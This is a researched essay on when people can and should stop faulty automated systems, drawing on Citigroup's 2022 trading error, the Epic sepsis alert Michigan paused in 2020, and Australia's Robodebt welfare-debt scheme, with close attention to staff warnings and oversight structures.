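A trader who wanted to sell $58 million of European shares typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of their value, creating an order for $444 billion. A price feed was also down, so the one figure the trader checked was minus 58 million, which looked right.

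The order system then displayed 711 warnings in one pop-up window, with only the first 18 visible. The trader overrode all the warnings that a trader could override, without scrolling down. Limits that traders could not override blocked $248 billion of the order. After a few more rejections, $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to sell it gradually over the day.

The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, gives the times:

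| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 08:48 | The desk that monitored the bank's own orders handed over to another desk because its staff were on leave |
| 08:56 | The algorithm started selling, and 284 alerts about unusually large orders appeared within six seconds |
| 09:07 | The trader looked at a risk screen and saw that the bank's position was badly wrong |
| 09:10 | After several attempts, the trader cancelled the order |
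| 09:31 | A second monitoring team e-mailed the covering desk about the order |
| About 13:30 | The second team had received no reply, so it followed up |

Citigroup's automatic controls suspended 242 of the 284 orders, but the other 42, worth $24.6 billion, could still trade. By 09:10, the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and the error cost it $48 million. The selling was stopped by the person who made the mistake, not by either of the two teams responsible for monitoring.

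The covering desk normally handled clients' orders. While the bank's own orders were selling, the desk's staff were answering clients' questions about the falling market, and phoning other desks and reading news services to find the cause. They did not escalate the 284 alerts. The second team's software had filtered out all but eight of the alerts about the order. The monitoring desk was also short-staffed, with one post vacant for a year.

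Citigroup's New York desk had limited the total value of such orders since 2013, and the FCA found that the same limit in London would have prevented the 2022 error. Another control suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far from its level when the order arrived. Staff raised that threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and nobody reviewed it again until after the error.

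The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, Britain's banking supervisor, describes earlier signs of trouble. After a smaller incident in 2020, a trader said that traders often saw the pop-up warning because of problems with data and price limits. The same year, the bank's internal auditors reported that managers in European share trading were not monitoring how often traders overrode warnings. Without that monitoring, the bank could not easily tell whether traders still took the warnings seriously.

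In May 2021 a software fault made Citigroup's systems send about 600 orders a second for one stock. The exchange noticed at 14:27. A technical support team at the bank could cancel the order, but it first sought approval from a trading desk. By the time the team had cancelled it, at 14:45, the system had generated 1,066,493 orders. That would take almost half an hour at 600 a second, so the fault had probably been running for more than ten minutes before the exchange noticed. The supervisor did not report how much of the delay came from seeking approval. Citigroup's own monitors missed the fault because the fault had also disabled the control that would have alerted them.

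The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of about £61.6 million, which was more than it had lost on the trade.

### Why stopping is easier in trading

Knight and Citigroup lost money from their errors, so nobody had to persuade them that the errors mattered. By contrast, a benefits agency that wrongly refuses claims may appear to save money, as HMRC's travel-data checks did, while the claimants bear the cost. A patient bears most of the harm from a missed diagnosis. Trading errors can also hurt other investors. The SEC found that Knight's trades had moved prices, giving some market participants worse prices and others better ones. Fines therefore still have a purpose in trading, because a firm's own losses do not include the harm to everyone else.

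Trading errors also become visible much sooner. A firm can check within seconds whether its actual position matches its intended one, and Citigroup's trader recognised the problem from one look at a screen. A wrong benefit decision may be discovered only after an appeal, and a missed diagnosis only when the patient returns.

Stopping is also easier to accept in trading than in benefits or medicine. A broker that stops trading for an hour loses business and annoys its customers, but they can often use another broker. A claimant cannot go to another benefits agency, and a hospital cannot postpone every scan until its software is repaired.

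By the threshold used earlier for the benefits agency, stopping is justified when the chance of a serious fault reaches C/L, the cost of the fallback divided by the cost of running a faulty system. Knight's fault cost about $10 million a minute. If disconnecting the router had cost $100,000 a minute in lost business, C/L would have been 0.01, and a 1% chance of a serious fault would have justified stopping. The benefits agency needed a 20% chance, even though it could fall back on an older version of its software.

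However, Knight took about 45 minutes to stop, despite a strong incentive and a visible loss. Its staff had no instructions for disconnecting the router.

### When stopping does harm

Cancelling orders does not undo completed trades. Knight still held its unwanted positions after the router stopped, and it had to sell some shares and buy others back at whatever price it could get.

Stopping an algorithm partway can also create risk. Traders often use algorithms to hedge, which means making one trade to offset the risk of another. Citigroup's intended $58 million sale was a hedge against a deal with a client. Suppose a bank takes on $100 million of exposure to share prices from a client and uses an algorithm to sell $100 million of shares over the day. If someone stops the algorithm after it has sold $40 million, the bank still has $60 million of exposure. A 2% fall in prices would cost it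 $1.2 million, even if the algorithm had been working correctly.

Blocking only one of two linked orders can have the same effect. In May 2018, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority, Citigroup had to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price to transfer a client's holding. The exchange rejected both orders because they were too large. Staff noticed the rejected purchase and resubmitted part of it, but did not see the rejected sale until the closing auction had ended. Citigroup therefore bought 2 million shares without selling any, and its order pushed up the price. When the price fell back the next morning, the bank lost $2.7 million.

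The EU regulation partly addresses this danger. A firm must be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorderly trading, and it must have another way to manage any remaining orders and positions. In the hedging example, a trader at the bank could sell the remaining $60 million of shares by hand. The trader would need to know which positions were still open and have access to a trading system that did not depend on the suspended algorithm.

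## What happens when hospital staff doubt an automated alert?

In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off an automated sepsis alert after nurses complained that it went off too often. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs stop working properly. About one in three patients who die in a US hospital has it, and early treatment can save lives. Switching off a useful sepsis alert may therefore lead to deaths, a more serious harm than the money a trading firm loses when it stops a sound algorithm.

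### How Michigan switched off its sepsis alert

The alert came from the Epic Sepsis Model, made by Epic Systems, whose software 56% of US hospitals and health systems use. The model scored each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, using vital signs, laboratory results and other records. Each hospital chose the score that triggered an alert. A lower threshold produces more alerts, and a higher one may miss patients (MedCity News, 2021). Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, report that the hospital's operations committee at Michigan set the threshold at 6, within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested.

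During the first wave of COVID-19, nurses at the University of Michigan's hospital reported that sepsis alerts had risen to levels that "felt untenable", according to the university's health policy institute (IHPI) in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. The hospital's clinical AI committee, chaired by Karandeep Singh, a doctor who also studies prediction models, took the alert out of use. The pause began between three and four weeks after the hospital's first COVID-19 admission, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021).

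Singh also co-wrote a letter about the episode, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021). The letter explains why the committee acted, but not how the nurses' complaints reached the committee. It mentions no replacement for the alert, so staff presumably went back to looking for sepsis without it. The model apparently kept running in the background, because Kamran and colleagues had scores for patients admitted as late as December 2020. If so, Michigan suspended only the alerts and could go on checking the model without disturbing anyone on the wards.

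### Counting the alerts

Wong, Cao and colleagues then counted sepsis alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan's. They applied a threshold of 6 at every hospital and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

| | Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | Three weeks after it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 | −35% |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 | +43% |
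| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% | More than doubled |

A ward of 30 patients would go from about three alerts a day to about six. Any nurse on the ward could notice the increase without pooling results with colleagues.

The share rose partly for a harmless reason. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many of their healthier patients were gone. Even if none of those missing patients would have set off an alert, the remaining patients would have produced the same 953 alerts as before, which would have raised the share only to 14%. The rest of the rise must have come from sicker patients or from a model that handled COVID-19 poorly.

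Finlayson and colleagues attributed the false alarms to "dataset shift", a mismatch between the data that developers used to build a model and the patients it now scores. Before 2020 a fever was a reasonable sign of bacterial sepsis, but COVID-19 also causes fever.

There is little evidence that the model became less accurate. Wong, Cao and colleagues did not test for this, and Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work in which the model separated patients with and without sepsis about equally well whether or not they had COVID-19. Both accounts could be right. If COVID-19 added a few points to everyone's score, the model would still rank patients in much the same order, but many more would cross a fixed threshold of 6. In that case, raising the threshold to 8 might have been enough.

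The committee did not need to settle this before acting. Wong, Cao and colleagues pointed out that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are short, and that hospitals had designed their responses to sepsis alerts around bacterial infections. The nurses were right about the number of alerts, and that was enough reason to pause them.

### The cases the alert missed

The model also missed cases of sepsis. This was a more serious fault, but the nurses were less likely to notice it because a missed case set off no alert for them to complain about.

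*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, and the model missed 1,709 (67%). It still produced alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations (18%), and only about 12% of those patients had sepsis. Staff who responded only to each patient's first alert would have had to examine eight patients to find one case.

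Doctors had already recognised most of the cases that the model correctly identified. Only 183 of those patients had not received timely antibiotics, or about one in 38 of all patients with an alert.

The researchers found that the model had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63. The AUC is the probability that a model scores a random patient who develops sepsis higher than a random patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh said that Epic had used a different definition of sepsis and that its analysis was not wrong. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated each one from when a clinician intervened, so the model had learned to predict which cases clinicians would recognise as sepsis and when they would recognise them.

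Epic replied that Michigan had set a low threshold, which would be expected to produce more false alarms, and cited a study of 11,500 patients that associated the system with a 4% reduction in deaths from sepsis, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The argument about the threshold is weak because Michigan's was within Epic's own suggested range, and a higher one would have missed more than the 67% of cases that Michigan's missed.

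Kamran and colleagues later tested how far the model depended on clinicians' own suspicions. They used 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations and varied the point at which they stopped counting the model's scores:

| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
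| Only those before any sign of treatment either | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model did no better than chance before a clinician had ordered a relevant test or treatment. One likely reason is that it used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who had just prescribed antibiotics might then see an alert, agree with it and wrongly conclude that the model worked. A hospital that judged the model by how often staff rejected its alerts would have made the same mistake.

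By the time the validation appeared in June 2021, hospitals had been using the model for at least three years. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care* counts 170 hospitals and care providers that had adopted it since 2017. The model did not need review by the US Food and Drug Administration, and no formal system monitored its performance across sites. Nurses at Michigan could show that the model sent too many alerts, but only a research team with access to patients' full records could show that it missed two cases in three.

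### The alert's return

Michigan's suspension was temporary. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied four health systems, including Michigan, that switched to the second version of the model, which Epic released in 2022. All four had used the original version for live alerts until they switched. Michigan switched in November 2024, so at some point after April 2020 it had brought back the version that its own researchers had criticised. The paper does not report when this happened, who made the decision or what threshold was used.

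The new version is better. Across 227,091 hospital visits, its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original on the same patients. When the researchers set the threshold so that each version caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the original. Michigan had the lowest figures of the four for the new version, at 0.82 and 13%.

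False alarms remain common. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would develop within 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, which covers another 31,951 hospitalisations, reports six false alerts for every true one. Wong, Currey and colleagues also simulated a rule that silenced repeat alerts for eight hours. It substantially reduced the number of alerts but did not make the remaining ones more accurate.

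In August 2025, according to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version. More than 100 organisations were still using the original, four years after the validation study.

### Who can switch off a hospital's model?

In their letter, Finlayson and colleagues recommend that each hospital set up a governance committee whose members understand both the AI system and its clinical use. The committee monitors accuracy and checks the model when equipment, software or the mix of patients changes. Frontline clinicians "flag" problems, such as a model that has begun to overestimate risk in one group of patients, and the committee conducts a formal review. The letter's checklist does not give frontline staff the power to pause a model. It mentions temporary deactivation only as a response to new diseases and other unexpected events, and its other remedies are mostly retraining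 or adjusting the model.

The letter requires the committee to make reporting easy and to tell anyone who reports a concern that it has noted the concern and, where appropriate, what it has done. Without such a reply, a nurse cannot know whether the committee has rejected a complaint or never read it.

Committees meet only periodically, so a hospital also needs someone who can act between meetings, such as the clinical lead in Gaube and colleagues' radiology example. That person would know when to stop the system if the hospital set a stop threshold like the one *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends.

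The figures from the 24 hospitals suggest how such a threshold might have worked for sepsis alerts. In the eight weeks before the first COVID-19 case, the share of patients with an alert never exceeded 10%. It then rose to 11% in the second week of the outbreak, 15% in the third and 21% in the fourth. A rule requiring a review at 12% would have taken effect in the third week, the week before Michigan paused its alerts. A single hospital's figures would fluctuate more than this average, so its threshold might have to be higher. The rule would also detect only a change in the number of alerts, so it would not have revealed that the model was missing two-thirds of sepsis cases, which was already true when the share was 9%.

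A hospital can find that kind of fault only by comparing the model's scores with what happened to its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues, citing a 2025 survey of US hospitals by Nong and colleagues, say health systems commonly adopt sepsis prediction tools without making this comparison. Results from other hospitals are a poor substitute. For the new version to catch 60% of cases, the threshold had to be 14 at Michigan but 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. The original model performed worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

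Hospital leaders have tended to see staff doubts as an obstacle. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* summarises interviews with 21 leaders at 15 US medical centres, who said that getting clinicians to accept sepsis alerts was a major barrier to introducing them. The review recommends more education and transparency. Both should help if the alert is sound, but the Michigan clinicians who distrusted the original model had good reason to.

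### Nurses' right to override, and its limits

US lawmakers have recently proposed several protections for health workers who disagree with an AI system. Khan (2026), in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, surveys these laws and bills. They differ in what they would allow a nurse to do:

| Measure | What it would do | Effect on the system |
|---|---|---|
| Right to Override Act (federal bill, 2025) | Let health workers override a recommendation when they judge this best for the patient | Keeps running |
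| AB 2575 (California bill, 2026) | Protect health workers from liability when an AI system causes harm | Keeps running |
| SB 3702 (Illinois bill, 2026) | Bar AI from performing tasks such as nursing assessments and triage decisions | Barred from those tasks, whether or not it makes errors |

None of the measures Khan describes lets a worker suspend a system, or obliges an employer to consider suspension after repeated overrides. The state laws already in force have the same limit. Washington requires a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny a healthcare benefit, which protects that patient but leaves the algorithm in use. Texas went further and prohibited the use of algorithms to deny healthcare benefits, but the ban gives staff no way to respond when a permitted system goes wrong.

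Fear of blame can also make a right to override hard to use. Khan asks who is liable when an algorithm's advice harms a patient, and cites the researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for the way workers absorb the blame when a system fails. If a nurse wrongly dismisses a sepsis alert, the record of the warning can be used against them. Following a false alert mostly loses the nurse time, although the patient may receive unnecessary antibiotics. Nurses who fear blame will tend to follow the alert even when they doubt it. California's liability bill addresses part of this problem. Another California bill, SB 1011, which covers critical infrastructure, at first prohibited performance targets that might push workers into accepting a model's recommendations, but a later version dropped this prohibition.

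Unions have tried to gain influence over the systems themselves. *Take the Mic* (2025), a report by the advocacy group TechEquity, cites a survey by the union National Nurses United as evidence that some AI tools ignore or override nurses' expertise and so endanger patients. The survey is useful evidence of what nurses experience, but it cannot show how often they were right when they disagreed with the software.

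TechEquity considers union contracts the most effective way for workers to influence technology. Its main healthcare example is the partnership between unions and Kaiser Permanente, a large US health provider, in which joint bodies of managers and workers deal with the design, introduction and later modification of technology. Such a body could take up a complaint that many nurses share, and it has a procedure for disputes. This comes closer to a power to suspend a system than an individual right to override does, though managers still have to agree. Some contracts also give unions a veto before a system starts. The transit authority in central Ohio, for example, needs the Transport Workers Union's consent before it introduces autonomous vehicles. Such a veto would not have helped at Michigan, where the trouble began more than a year after the hospital started using the model.

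Michigan's nurses had no formal power to stop the alert, but they succeeded because a committee with that power took their complaints seriously. It probably helped that the committee's chair studied such models and that all the nurses were complaining about the same thing at once.

### The hospitals' case for central control

Hospitals have a good reason not to let each ward switch off a sepsis alert, because these alerts in general appear to save lives. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combines 18 studies and finds a 19% lower risk of death with an alert system. The best evidence in another review, *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, concerns a different alert called TREWS. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on it within three hours than when they did not. In *Epic's director of nursing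 discusses new research*, the director told Healthcare IT News that a trial of Epic's alert at MetroHealth in Cleveland went well enough to end early, and that the hospital then turned the alert on for all emergency patients.

These results do not show that every alert helps. Clinicians may have responded faster to TREWS when they had more time, and having more time would also have improved their patients' chances. MetroHealth combined its alert with a new way of working, and the account comes from the vendor. Kamran and colleagues cite a study of the original Epic model that found patients with sepsis did not receive antibiotics any sooner.

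The argument for central control holds even if the alert is not very good, because a single ward sees too little of its benefit to judge. In the Michigan validation, the model produced alerts for about 150 patients a week, of whom about four had sepsis and had not received timely antibiotics. If the hospital had 30 wards of equal size, each would have had about five patients with alerts a week, but only one every seven or eight weeks whom the alert might have helped. After a month, nurses on a ward could reasonably conclude that the alert was useless. Switching it off across the hospital would have removed a possible warning for about 200 patients a year.

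Staff may also come to depend on an alert. Finlayson and colleagues mention that radiologists became worse at finding disease after relying too heavily on software that reads mammograms. If nurses look for sepsis less carefully than they once did, a ward that turns off its alert will be less safe than it was before the alert existed. Wong, Currey and colleagues wanted to test the old and new models silently side by side, but could not because the hospitals relied on the alerts to care for patients.

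A central committee can arrange extra checks before it suspends an alert, and it can see the results from every ward. But its members do not have to read the alerts, and nurses at Michigan were the first to report that there were too many. As a compromise, a ward could use the eight-hour silencing rule to mute repeat alerts for a patient whom a nurse had just examined. First alerts would continue while the committee decided whether to suspend the model.

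## Why did staff warnings not stop Australia's Robodebt scheme?

The Australian scheme known as Robodebt used tax records to claim back welfare payments, often from people who owed nothing. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A*, which introduces a later inquiry into officials' conduct. Welfare staff complained for longer, and to more senior people, than the Michigan nurses who got an alert paused within weeks, but the scheme continued. The nurses succeeded because they complained to a committee that could switch the alert off.

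The Department of Human Services (DHS) ran the scheme and paid benefits through its Centrelink service, while the Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for welfare policy. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, investigated both departments and reported in July 2023. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview of the commission's findings.

### How averaging created debts

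By law, a person's benefit depended on what they earned in each fortnight. The tax office had only the totals that employers reported, often for a whole financial year. DHS used software to compare each total with the income the person had declared, and asked the person to explain any difference online. If the person did not reply, could not explain the difference or simply confirmed the total, the software spread the total evenly over the fortnights in the period the employer had given and used that average to recalculate the benefit.

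Suppose a woman is out of work for 13 fortnights and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. She then finds a job, stops claiming and earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the other 13. Suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100 a fortnight. (The real rates were more complicated.)

| | Each fortnight out of work | Each fortnight in work |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned | A$0 | A$2,000 |
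| What the software assumed she earned | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | A$500 | None |
| Benefit the software allowed | A$50 | None |

Her employer reported A$26,000 for the year, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight over 26 fortnights. The software therefore calculated that DHS had overpaid her by A$450 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, or A$5,850. DHS added a 10% "recovery fee", which brought the bill to A$6,435, even though she had declared her income correctly and owed nothing.

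Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight of the period the employer reports. Many people on benefits have irregular work, so the method was wrong for a large group, and for the same reason each time. Anyone who compared one such debt with the person's payslips could see the error, whereas the faulty rule in the earlier benefits example took hundreds of cases to detect.

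In November 2014, before the scheme began, David Mason, an official at the Department of Social Services (DSS), called its income-averaging method "flawed" because the law required a fortnightly assessment, as Macdonald recounts in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (2023). The department's lawyers raised the same concern. But the proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging, and it stated that the scheme needed no new legislation. The scheme accounted for most of the A$1.7 billion that the government expected to save over five years from a wider package.

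The 2015 pilots were another warning, because only about 40% of the people DHS wrote to made contact. The Royal Commission concluded that, at that rate, 60% of the planned reviews would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate. DHS planned 866,857 reviews, so it could have expected about 520,000 such debts.

### How DHS took staff out of the process

Before Robodebt, a mismatch with the tax data was only a reason to investigate. DHS picked about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year. A compliance officer checked each one, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for exact dates and amounts before DHS decided whether to claim a debt.

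From September 2016, DHS sent 20,000 letters a week. The expected savings depended on keeping staff out of the process, so DHS left the compliance division's phone number out of the letters and told officers to direct people to the website. DHS was deliberately reducing the share of decisions that reviewers see, which is s in the earlier formula for errors left standing. By 27 January 2017, it had used averaging to claim debts from 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online system.

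### Colleen Taylor's warnings

Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, first objected in early 2016, before the scheme went online. Staff still handled the cases themselves but relied on the tax data if a person did not respond, so Taylor could see the problem in individual files.

One staff member emailed her supervisor and the Compliance Help Desk, which advised officers. She wrote that officers had to "ignore evidence that no debt exists" and that the Department of Human Services was asking them "to commit a fraudulent act". The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Day 19 − Hearing Block 2, 13 December 2022* (2022) lists these emails among its exhibits, along with her reply to a national manager's update.

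In January 2017, after weeks of critical press coverage, the head of DHS, Kathryn Campbell, emailed all staff to say that DHS was still assessing income and handling debts in the same way as before, according to The Canberra Times. Taylor knew this was wrong. In February she sent Campbell a message headed "Respectful correction", in which she described a "very dramatic change" over the previous 18 months and wrote, "you are being misled". Taylor's 2016 emails appear next to forwarded copies of this message in the exhibit lists, so she probably attached them.

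The table sets out what each recipient could probably have done, judging by their role, and what followed.

| Recipient | What they could do | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Pass the concern to managers | A year later, officers still could not use evidence already on file |
| Compliance Help Desk | Explain the instructions, or question them with the people who wrote them | The same |
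| National manager | Raise the problem with the department's leaders | Someone forwarded her reply, but averaging continued |
| Campbell, as head of DHS | Stop averaging, or advise the minister to stop it | Senior officials met Taylor, and staff drafted a reply |

At the meeting, the officials assured Taylor they were considering her suggestions. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Day 21 − Hearing Block 2, 15 December 2022* (2022) lists several emails about drafting and updating the reply to her. One is listed with the written procedure for investigating a customer's record, presumably because somebody was comparing her account with the official instructions. Taylor retired in July 2017, convinced that nothing would change.

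Taylor could therefore escalate her warning to the top of the department, and she got an answer. But nobody was required to test whether she was right, or to stop averaging until they had. DHS could have tested this with little effort by obtaining the payslips for 100 averaged debts and counting how many of the debts were real.

### What other staff reported

Luke Baker, who reviewed disputed decisions for Centrelink between 2014 and 2017, told the Royal Commission that there was "no rationale" for how the debts arose and that staff had no training in reviewing them (InDaily, 2023). Files used to include an explanation from the debt team, but Robodebt files did not. Without it, a reviewer could not easily tell whether a debt was wrong, let alone why. InDaily also reported that a worker who raised concerns received a formal caution and had to stay away from debt matters.

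*‘So sad, too bad’ response to robodebt impacts* (The QLDR) reports that when Taren Preston, a social worker, told senior officers that the debts were distressing people, they would answer "so sad, too bad". Melissa Donnelly, who leads the public service union, said managers had ignored, silenced and in some cases threatened staff who spoke up. *More Robodebt frontline staff accounts posted ahead of Royal Commission's final report* (Johnson, 2023) cites anonymous submissions to the Royal Commission that said staff and their bosses knew the debt recovery was illegal.

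People wrote those submissions after the scheme had collapsed, when it was easier to be certain. Taylor's emails are stronger evidence because Taylor wrote them while the scheme was still running.

On 10 January 2017 the minister for human services, Alan Tudge, learned that a long-serving Centrelink employee had described problems with the system to a journalist. Within 15 minutes Tudge had dictated a response, which did not address the incorrect debts, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. The employee had listed five kinds of error, including income counted twice because the software failed to match an employer's name. The Department of Human Services dismissed the claims as "incorrect" but also decided to introduce a manual check. The Royal Commission took that decision as tacit confirmation that some of the concerns were valid.

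### Why correcting cases did not expose the fault

The instructions often prevented officers from correcting a case at all. The employee who spoke to the journalist said officers were not allowed to check the software's results against evidence that the person or their employer had already provided. A welfare rights service told a parliamentary inquiry about a similar problem involving a client with an acquired brain injury. The inquiry used the case to show that staff could not override the automated process, in an account reproduced by the law blog barnoldlaw (2022).

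DHS managers also judged the scheme by the wrong measures, the number of reviews completed and the amount saved. If the woman in the example pays the A$6,435, the scheme appears to have recovered an overpayment. If she has moved and never sees the letter, the debt stands and DHS sends it to a collector. If she finds her old payslips and proves that she owes nothing, staff close the case. A manager who counts reviews and savings would not see a software error in any of these outcomes.

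A more useful figure would have been the share of averaged debts that shrank or disappeared once people produced payslips. This share is a kind of override rate, and a high one would have been hard to dismiss.

The department's explanation for wrong debts also gave it no reason to question its method. DHS told the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, that it used averaging only when people had not taken the chance to provide information. On that view, the person had caused the error by not replying, and a corrected debt showed that the process worked. The Royal Commission knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after DHS claimed debts from them. It found that these deaths may have led to reviews of the individual cases, but not to a substantive review of the scheme.

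Throughout 2016, briefings to the minister reported record numbers of reviews and the resulting savings, but left out staff concerns and faults in the system. Poor information might therefore explain why ministers did not act that year. It cannot explain what happened after January 2017, when newspapers were reporting many wrong debts, Campbell had received Taylor's message and, as the Royal Commission found, Tudge knew the scheme was sending out inaccurate debt notices.

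### The pause in 2017

DHS did suspend the online system once. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), it paused the system in January 2017 to deal with problems people had using it. Taylor's message to Campbell arrived the following month, which was a good time to reconsider averaging because DHS had already gone through the disruption of stopping the system.

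The outcome then depended largely on the Ombudsman, who had begun to investigate the scheme and its legality. DSS had the 2014 legal advice, which cast doubt on averaging, but the Royal Commission found that a deputy secretary, Serena Wilson, did not mention it when she met the Ombudsman's staff on 16 January. DSS instead supplied new advice from one of its own lawyers, who wrote that DHS could rely on averaged income "as a last resort". The advice cited no legislation or case law for this, and the Royal Commission found that pressure on the lawyer had influenced it.

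When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, DSS handed over the 2014 document and falsely explained that new legislation was no longer needed because DHS had since changed the process to let people correct the tax data. The plan had always included that opportunity.

The Ombudsman's report in April 2017 criticised many technical problems but concluded that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law. DHS then resumed the online system, and averaging continued. Ministers and officials cited the report for the next two years whenever anyone questioned the scheme.

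DHS carried out 220,439 reviews under the online system before 2017, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023). It carried out 928,751, about 81% of the total, under the two programmes that followed. If DHS had required a check of averaged debts against payslips before resuming reviews, it could have avoided most of the harm.

### Why other outside checks failed

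People could appeal against their debts to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and some won because averaging alone could not prove that they owed anything. DHS followed the tribunal's orders in each case but kept using averaging for everyone else. If it disagreed with the rulings, it should have referred them to DSS, which could consider an appeal to the tribunal's higher level that might have produced a more authoritative decision on the method. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other people whose debts were based on averaging could not easily learn about them.

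The tax office had unusual leverage because the scheme depended on its data. In July 2017 one of its senior directors, Tyson Fawcett, asked DHS for an urgent assurance about how it used the data, and asked it to "cease and desist" until it gave one. The tax office could presumably have stopped new reviews by withholding future data, but the scheme ran for another two years. The Royal Commission found that DHS's lack of transparency had frustrated the tax office's attempts to learn more.

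In July 2017, the barrister Peter Hanks argued at a conference that averaging was unlawful. A senior DHS lawyer in the audience sent Campbell a summary. DHS had hired the consultants PwC to help with the scheme's problems. PwC prepared a critical report, but the government never took delivery of it.

In 2018 a tribunal ruling and an academic article finally prompted DSS to ask an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, whether averaging was lawful. In August the firm advised in a draft that DHS could not determine a person's entitlement this way. DSS left the advice in draft and did not act on it. The Royal Commission thought the advice should have led to an immediate suspension, or at least an immediate request for advice from the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers. The Ombudsman again had doubts about the scheme's legality that year, but DHS persuaded him to leave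 the question out of a follow-up report in 2019.

These checks failed for different reasons. The tribunal ruled on the right question, but only in individual cases. The Ombudsman could examine the whole scheme but had false information. The department did not want the lawyers' answer, although it was correct.

### How averaging ended

In 2019 Masterton and Amato asked the Federal Court to review their debts. Government lawyers advised DHS in March that averaging could not establish a debt in Masterton's case and that no law allowed DHS to assume one. DHS could either defend averaging in court and get a ruling, or recalculate the debt from other evidence, reduce it to zero and hope the case ended.

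DHS chose to recalculate Masterton's debt, in effect overriding a single output, to avoid a judgment on the system. But on the government lawyers' suggestion, it also took steps to get the Solicitor-General's opinion.

The responsible minister, Stuart Robert, signed a briefing on the Masterton case on 22 June. The briefing contained a warning that the government would have to consider new legislation or different administrative arrangements if it lost, according to an extract from the Royal Commission's report posted on the blog North Coast Voices.

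In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data could not prove a debt by itself. DHS would also need evidence that the person had earned a steady income over exactly the period the employer had reported. The government then moved to settle the Amato case. On 19 November, shortly before the settlement became final, Robert announced that DHS would no longer claim debts based solely on averaged income. As part of the settlement, the Federal Court declared that averaged income data could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed.

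The Australian government's 2023 response credits the Federal Court with ending Robodebt, which is broadly fair, although the government stopped the scheme before the court made its declaration. The Solicitor-General's advice gave ministers the reason to stop, and the Amato case made it difficult to set that advice aside, as DSS had done with the Clayton Utz draft. The government stopped the scheme nearly four years after Taylor's first emails.

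The existing averaged debts remained after the government stopped raising new ones. Lawyers for the people affected began a class action on the day of Robert's announcement. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government would certainly lose part of the case, and the government then agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people. It also wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. The scheme had recovered just over A$750 million, according to The New Daily (2024), so the refunds returned almost all of it.

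### What happened to the officials

A taskforce at the Australian Public Service Commission examined the conduct of 16 current and former officials. It found that 12 of them had broken the public service code of conduct a total of 97 times, according to InDaily's *Robodebt public servants ‘lost their way’ and broke rules* (2024). SBS reported that Campbell was responsible for 12 of the breaches and Renée Leon, who succeeded her as head of DHS, for 13. The taskforce did not name the other ten.

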